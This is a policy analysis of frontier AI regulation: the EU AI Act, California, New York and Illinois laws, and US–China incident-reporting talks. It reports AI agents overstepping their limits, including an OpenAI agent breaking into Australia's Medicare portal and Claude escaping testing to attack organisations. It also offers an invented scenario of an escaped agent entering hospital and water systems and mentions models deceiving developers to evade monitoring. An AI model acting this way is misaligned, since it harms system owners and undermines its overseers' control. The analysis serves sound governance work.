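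The accord does less than the earlier pledges to prepare for legislation. It says only that codifying the measures may eventually make sense, whereas the July 2023 text presents binding rules as the aim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's view is closer to administration policy, since Trump has resisted new safety rules. Still, six leading companies have now agreed in writing that outside audits and board oversight are appropriate, so it would be awkward for them to tell Congress that such requirements are unworkable.

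The accord also came when the public wanted more action on AI safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks earlier and reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. A signing ceremony at the White House may have eased some of that pressure without creating any duty. So for now, the objection that pledges displace law fits federal policy better than the defence of them does. The accord does not, however, prevent Congress or the states from legislating.

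The companies could answer much of the criticism by reporting on their own compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish, six months after making a pledge, what they have done to keep each part of it. For the accord, that would be late March 2027. A report that named each auditor and its main findings would let outsiders judge whether the controls work, but none of the accord's reported clauses requires one.

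## National and state laws on frontier AI

The European Union and three American states now legally require developers to publish a safety framework, which was the central promise of the Seoul pledges, and to report serious incidents. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, has passed no law on frontier AI, and the Trump administration wants Congress to override the state laws. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. The EU and state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and none required it to tell Australia.

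### Which promises became duties

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine include four measures: a developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Companies had promised roughly this at Seoul. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

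Most of the harder promises have not become law. In Seoul, ministers planned shared thresholds for severe risk, but under the state laws each company defines its own. Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires developers to give government testers a model before release. The companies' promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous has become enforceable only indirectly. California can fine a large developer that does not comply with its own framework, so the promise has some legal force there if it is written into the framework. But the developer can weaken that promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

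### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to CSIS, developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model is trained with at least 10^25 operations, or the European Commission's AI Office designates a smaller model as a systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

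The EU's upper threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in Biden's repealed order, which the American states copied. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's stricter duties would cover about 18 models and the state laws three at most. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch AI can count only the models it has estimates for, and developers often keep their training computation secret.

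The act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act, but have to show the Commission in some other way that they do. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified people. Companies complained that this requirement went beyond the act. Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

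These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations of their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of annual sales.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, the first test of its new powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an investigation of how far the new rules reach. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in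 January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, so neither company yet faces formal proceedings.

The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers quoted in October doubted that the act reaches that far. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not escaped agents. If the lawyers are right, the act does not protect Europeans from a model until it goes on sale, even though an agent can break into other people's systems while its developer is still testing it.

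### California, New York and Illinois

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models but requires much less of their developers. His stated objection therefore does little to explain the difference between the two bills. The industry's strong opposition to SB 1047 probably explains more.

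New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois based much of its law on those of New York and California but added a mandatory annual audit.

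| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Large frontier developers |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Same as California | Framework and model reports; audit summary |
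| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who normally receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Annual |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

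Sources disagree about the Illinois deadline. CSIS gives 15 days, while Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline is more likely to be right, because the Republicans wrote after the governor signed the law and a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft gives the same deadline.

Developers with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. In California and New York, they must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. But the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers, so neither state can fine a smaller one for failing to report or publish.

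New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the new office's costs. This registration is not a licence, because the officials who receive the statement do not decide whether the model is safe.

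The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may matter more, since a company caught lying to a state attorney general would lose customers and invite lawsuits. California and New York keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous yearly totals, so the public will learn little directly from the reports.

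Still, few large developers can avoid all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws together amount to a national standard in practice. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

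### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain's reasons for not legislating have changed since 2023, when Sunak thought it was too early to write sensible rules. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the election of July 2024, and the new government repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech that month. Parliament has passed no such law since, most likely because ministers want American investment and fear a dispute with Washington. AISI also depends on American companies voluntarily giving it access to their models, which gives ministers another reason to avoid annoying those companies but is also the best argument for a law.

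South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Korea has formally gone further than Britain, but such small fines give a large developer little financial reason to comply.

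China regulated generative AI before Bletchley. Its interim measures, in effect since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The EU and the American states have no such compulsory check before release. But China's check is largely about political content, and it does not cover models that companies keep for internal use. China later made companies label AI-generated content, and in January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law called for better monitoring of AI risks without setting detailed duties for frontier developers.

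### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress can override a state law by statute and a court can strike one down, but a president cannot cancel one by executive order. Trump's December 2025 order therefore puts pressure on states instead. According to CSIS, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The White House's Action Plan had already proposed in July 2025 that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award money.

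The order's main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. This worry is reasonable for the hundreds of AI bills states have introduced, but much weaker for the three frontier laws, which closely resemble each other and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The task force would also struggle to show that these laws conflict with federal law, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. It would probably have to argue that they burden trade between states too heavily, which is hard to prove against a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

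In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it, and a second attempt also failed. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would replace state rules. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the administration defended this plan by pointing to "woke" state laws, including the RAISE Act. That is an odd description of the amended act, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, not bias or discrimination.

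For security reasons, the administration has been willing to restrict who may use an AI model, but it has not required the model's developer to publish a safety framework. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS.

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law to override state AI laws. California's SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how California should carry out SB 53 and argued that the state's choices matter for AI governance worldwide.

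The state laws allow for a federal one. California's statute gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and the state can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. New York can do the same but would still require copies of the reports. CSIS argues that Congress should treat the states' work as a trial and build on it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, Americans would again depend on company pledges.

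### The Medicare breach: who had to report what?

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a useful test case for these laws because its dates are unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails and messages released in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that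 it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or other personal information.

Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

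OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach, and at least another 29 to write to Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay, because OpenAI could not have reported the breach before noticing it. The table shows the reporting deadline under each law if the breach had qualified, the law had been in force, and the reporting period had started on 12 August.

| Law | In force in June 2026? | Would the breach qualify? | Who would receive the report | Latest date |
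|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Almost certainly not | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably not | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 15 August |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but not yet enforceable | Unclear | AI Office | 17 August |

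SB 53 was the only state law in force, and it defines a "critical safety incident" very narrowly. The definition covers a model escaping control, or the theft of its weights, only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, which means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nothing known about the Medicare breach fits this definition, and an agent that did $900 million of damage to Australian hospitals' computers without hurting anyone might not fit it either.

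California officials had already applied the definition to a similar case, the attack on Hugging Face, and concluded that it fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

The EU's definition is broader, and its deadlines depend on the type of incident. Under its code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harm. The Medicare breach could fall under the five-day rule. However, no European organisation is known to have been harmed, and OpenAI could cite the research exemption if the agent was part of a test. The breach happened six weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but OpenAI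 still had not told Australia about the breach by the time those powers began.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. The EU's reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in Europe. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the US federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments. New York may share them with "other governmental entities", which could perhaps include a foreign government, but officials would decide that case by case. Both states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours, but only when someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a direct duty to tell a foreign government, since on a generous reading the authority might be a foreign police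 force.

Australia had no AI safety law in 2026, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027. Its existing data breach rules mostly place duties on the organisation that holds the data. That was Services Australia, which did not know about the intrusion, so OpenAI probably broke no reporting law. Australia also could not appeal to its partners under the Bletchley Declaration, which contains no duty to report incidents, or use the US–China incident channel, which links only those two governments.

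*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen a law the company once opposed. A lower threshold would help, but only by getting the news to the state government sooner. A simpler addition would require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission. California could impose this requirement on its own developers without negotiating with anyone, and it would also protect system owners outside the state, such as a hospital in Melbourne.

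### Coordination or separate responses?

The three American laws are coordinated. New York's legislators rewrote their act to match California's, and Illinois built on both and provided for "interoperability" with some other regimes. The states did not need an international agreement for this, because one legislature can copy another's text.

European and American AI laws resemble each other more because they shared advisers and lobbyists than because the EU exported its model. CSIS doubts that it did, and describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in several processes at once. Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for another part of the code and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. US federal policy also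 had some influence, because the states took their threshold from Biden's order.

The Seoul pledges probably also helped, but it is hard to say how much, because leading developers had begun publishing frameworks before the summit and might have continued anyway.

Governments did not coordinate the reporting rules that matter most when an incident crosses a border. An incident that violates fundamental rights may be reportable under EU rules but not in California. California also allows three times as long as the EU's code for reporting a serious cyberattack, and may not require a report at all. None of these laws requires one government to send its reports to another. The Bletchley Declaration probably did not drive this legislation. Britain, which hosted the summit, has no such law, and the American laws came from states that never endorsed the declaration, against the wishes of the federal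 government, which did.

The similarities between these laws are therefore better evidence that governments face a common problem, and are advised by the same small group of people, than that they are keeping international commitments. Similar laws could still make later coordination easier. A developer that already writes one framework for California and the EU would lose little if the two accepted each other's audits, and officials who already collect incident reports would need only permission and a contact list to share them.

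## US–China agreements on AI risk

The EU and three American states have passed laws requiring developers to report serious AI incidents to officials at home, but none of those laws requires one government to warn another. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a standing dialogue on AI. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions. The published text on the dialogue and the channel is a few sentences long and omits most of what an official would need to know to send a warning.

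### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round took place under President Biden.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little by doing so, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine, and they arranged no way to check it. But both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

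### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In a commentary, Fudan University's AI governance centre credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries (Fudan University, 2026). In July, after reports that Trump expected to discuss AI with Xi, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI (第一财经, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026), but he did not explain what the consensus was.

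The detailed negotiation seems to have taken place in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

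Two days before the New York talks, CNN published a story about a near miss, which is retold in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. In the spring, during the US–Iran conflict, an American military analyst used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship, but a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

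The commentary suggests that this story led to the incident channel. Its main evidence is that the story came first, and neither government has linked the two. AI was on the leaders' agenda by July, so the story cannot have put it there, although it may have made officials keener to announce something.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its version late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. The wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

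| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
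| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so close that officials very likely negotiated a common text. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that officials count the New York talks as the first.

The American and Chinese texts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept "artificial intelligence" in its own text. This hardly matters for now, because the Trump administration uses the new term for all AI. But if American officials later defined "super intelligence" more narrowly, as researchers do, an incident involving an ordinary agent might fall under the Chinese wording but not the American.

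Neither text defines "incident." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side has explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel.

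Each government also told its own audience that the dialogue had limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A journalist in Beijing asked whether China had accepted the limited American focus on safety and alerts in place of the broader international rules it usually calls for. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue (俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

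### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

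The exchange on testing could be the most useful part of the dialogue, though Bessent said only that he expected one. China did not join the 2023 statement on testing models before release and is not a member of the international network of testing institutes. If Chinese and American testers compared methods, they would at least learn whether they measured the same dangers.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a television interview the next day, Bessent listed an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne quotes him as saying the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same answer, he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later referred to launching a "major military operation".

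The first rule covers every military decision an AI system makes, including a drone's choice of a single truck as a target, while the others cover only large operations. If a commander approves an offensive and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, the others allow it because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first rule probably does not allow it.

The Chinese readout, the government's published summary of the meeting, does not settle which rule the presidents meant. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but the readout does not mention military decisions, and the action plan it mentions is for the relationship as a whole. The term "super intelligence"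 appears only in its summary of Trump's remarks, in a list of areas for closer cooperation that also includes farm products and energy.

The Lima statement of 2024 is better documented than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments published it. It is also stricter about the decisions it covers, since it calls for human "control" rather than human "involvement". The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more decisions if China confirmed it. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

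The near miss with the cargo ship also shows that human involvement is little guarantee of safety. An analyst asked the chatbot for the report and officers ordered the aircraft into the air, so the operation would have satisfied either version of Bessent's rule. American forces still nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report. The ship's crew were safe only because someone had the time and authority to question the report. A useful rule would have to protect that time, for example by requiring an officer to check the evidence behind an AI report before anyone acts on it.

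### How an incident channel would have to work

For a channel to work, the parties must agree on what triggers a message, who sends it, who receives it, what it contains, how quickly it must arrive, and what the recipient must do next. The United States and the Soviet Union took 25 years to settle most of these points for nuclear weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union began by improving communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive, and the following year the two governments set up a direct line. It used teleprinters, although people often call it the "red telephone" when they compare the new AI channel to it. Written messages left less room for mistakes in translation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, so both sides would know quickly if it failed.

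A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The definition was short, but clear enough for an officer to apply in the middle of the night. Because it included unexplained incidents, neither government had to wait until it understood what had happened.

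In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open permanently staffed centres in Washington and Moscow, which settled who would send and receive routine notices. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. Staff exchanged these notices year after year, so they had practice using the system before any crisis.

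AI incidents are harder to define than nuclear detonations, which are unmistakable and involve weapons that only governments have. Companies run most advanced AI systems, and an intrusion by an escaped agent can look much like one by a criminal or a spy. Governments could decide when to use the channel based on the type of system affected, such as hospitals, power grids or military networks, or on the cause, such as an agent acting outside its instructions. The type of system is easier to apply as a test, because the victim notices the damage long before anyone knows the cause. But a channel that covered every hospital intrusion would soon fill up with reports of ordinary crime.

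Easy Mandarin News' *The U.S. and China Plan to Establish a Communication Channel* (2026), a retelling for language learners, lists some of the same gaps: which incidents the two countries must report, who reports them and how much they share. It also cites experts who think each side could describe an incident's causes, effects and handling without revealing company secrets. That seems right for most incidents, because a recipient that knows which addresses and stolen accounts the agent is using can block them without knowing how anyone trained the model.

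### When nobody answers

Hotlines have worked best when each side wanted to explain itself. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

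Hotlines between the United States and China have a less encouraging record. The two countries agreed to set up one between their leaders in the late 1990s and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in China who would speak to them. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when the United States had used its hotline to Beijing, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence chiefs.

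Chinese officials may stay silent even when the line works, because they lack the authority to speak before their leaders have settled on a position, which can take days. Beijing has also used silence as a protest. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. In the Shenzhen readout, Xi's request for coordination on AI appears in the same paragraph as a warning that the United States must act correctly on Taiwan to avoid major swings in the relationship. China would be least likely to answer during a dispute over Taiwan, when an incident would be most likely to lead to conflict.

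Regular test calls would help a little. They cannot make the other side answer, but they let a government find out that it has lost the channel before it needs to use it. North and South Korea used to call each other at fixed times every working day, so when the North stopped answering in April 2023, the South noticed at once.

### An invented incident

Suppose an American company is testing an agent in California on a Friday evening. The agent escapes from the test, steals a password and enters the booking system of a hospital group in Guangdong. From there it reaches the network of a city water company. By Sunday the hospitals are cancelling operations and Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to servers in Virginia, but the company doesn't notice until Monday.

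| Stage | In this example | What the public texts leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hospitals cancel operations, but nobody has died | Whether this counts as an incident, and who decides |
| First contact | China knows about the intrusion before the United States does | Whether the victim can open the channel with a question |
| Sender | The company knows which agent it was; the government does not | Which agency sends the warning, and whether the company must inform it |
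| Recipient | It is Sunday night in Beijing | Which Chinese body answers, and whether anyone is on duty |
| Content | Stolen accounts, server addresses, how to shut the agent out | How much each side must share, and what it may keep secret |
| Time limit | The agent could reach the water pumps within hours | Whether any deadline applies |
| Reply | China confirms the message and asks for help | Whether it must reply, or hold off retaliating while it checks |
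| Afterwards | The agent has copied patients' records | Who confirms that the incident is over, and what happens to the data |

In this scenario, the United States could not warn China until Monday. By then, Chinese officials would have spent a day looking at what appeared to be an American attack on hospitals, and they would need a way to ask about it sooner. The channel should therefore accept questions as well as warnings, even when the government asking does not yet know that an AI system is involved.

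The American government might also have no information to share. California's narrow definition of an incident probably would not require the company to report the intrusion, and the Medicare breach showed that a developer can take weeks to document what its agent has done. A channel between the governments can work only as quickly as developers detect incidents and are required to report them at home, so it needs domestic rules that neither government has announced.

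Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government whose hackers had been caught could also blame an escaped agent. The company could make its account more credible by announcing in advance the minute it would shut the agent down. If the intrusion stopped at that minute, the officials would have some evidence that the company controlled the agent, though not that the escape was an accident.

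The example is also easier to handle than some real incidents would be, because the agent runs on one company's computers. If someone in a third country had downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American port, neither Beijing nor the model's developer could shut it down. The United States would still want to tell China, and might want its help understanding the model, but neither text makes clear whether the channel covers such a case.

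### Chip controls and Trump's refusal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said in the interview that Nvidia's H200, which he called its second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips. He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

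The negotiators seem to have dealt with this conflict by leaving chips out of the talks. According to the Huxiu commentary, Greer said export controls were not on the agenda in New York. Earlier in September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and Chinese officials protested but still came to the talks. The restrictions of 16 November did not stop the Shenzhen meeting either, which the Chinese readout called positive and constructive. Also on 16 November, a reporter in Beijing asked whether the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains would affect the summit, and the spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about the summit (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

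Chip controls can still weaken the channel, because they give each side a reason to hide bad news. If a Chinese company lost control of a powerful model, a warning to Washington would reveal both the failure and how advanced the model was. American officials could use that information to argue for tighter controls, so Chinese officials might wait to see whether they could contain the problem quietly. The United States has a similar reason to keep quiet, since admitting that an American model had escaped would help China sell its own models elsewhere. The two governments could reduce this fear by promising not to base new restrictions on a warning, but the promise would be hard to enforce.

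Trump has limited how far the talks can go. Days after the September summit, he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Easy Mandarin News's retelling, he said the United States was ahead and should not develop technology jointly or hand over its companies' secrets. In the Chinese readout of the White House meeting, however, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and strengthen cooperation (李 and 颜 (2026), in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*). The readout is China's paraphrase, so Trump may have spoken less warmly than it suggests.

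Refusing joint work is compatible with the incident channel, because a government can warn a rival about a dangerous agent without sharing research, just as the United States and the Soviet Union announced missile tests without sharing missile designs. The refusal is less compatible with Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models, because a government that receives a good test for dangerous capabilities also learns what its rival's models can do.

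### Useful or symbolic?

Most analysts who value the September agreement value regular contact between the two governments more than the text. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before an emergency, though they note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that crisis-management arrangements and contact between working-level officials could make the stability of the relationship "more durable and institutionalized". *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state news site 中国经济网, also describes the dialogue as a permanent platform that could reduce misjudgement.

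Sceptics argue that the two governments have so far agreed to have a channel without agreeing on its purpose. According to the Huxiu commentary, they had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious national security threat, and China had not publicly named anyone to run its end. Bessent has led the work for the United States, presumably because he also leads the trade talks, although the Treasury would not normally handle an escaped AI agent. The agreement creates no legal duty, so either president could abandon it at any time. The sceptics' best evidence is China's record with earlier hotlines, which were also officially announced.

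The sceptics are right about the channel as it stood in November 2026, but its missing parts are not especially hard to add. Two staffed offices, a one-page list of incidents and a daily test call would need no treaty and reveal no secrets. If the governments still haven't agreed on these after several more meetings, the channel will look like a symbol that helped both presidents present their summits as successes. Their next chance is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, though they also have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to settle there.

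## Whether competition rules out cooperation

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what its developers build. Many officials and company leaders think competition makes such limits impossible. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. A country that slows its own development will lose the lead.
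3. No country can trust its rivals to slow down as well.
4. Therefore no government with a chance of leading will accept limits.

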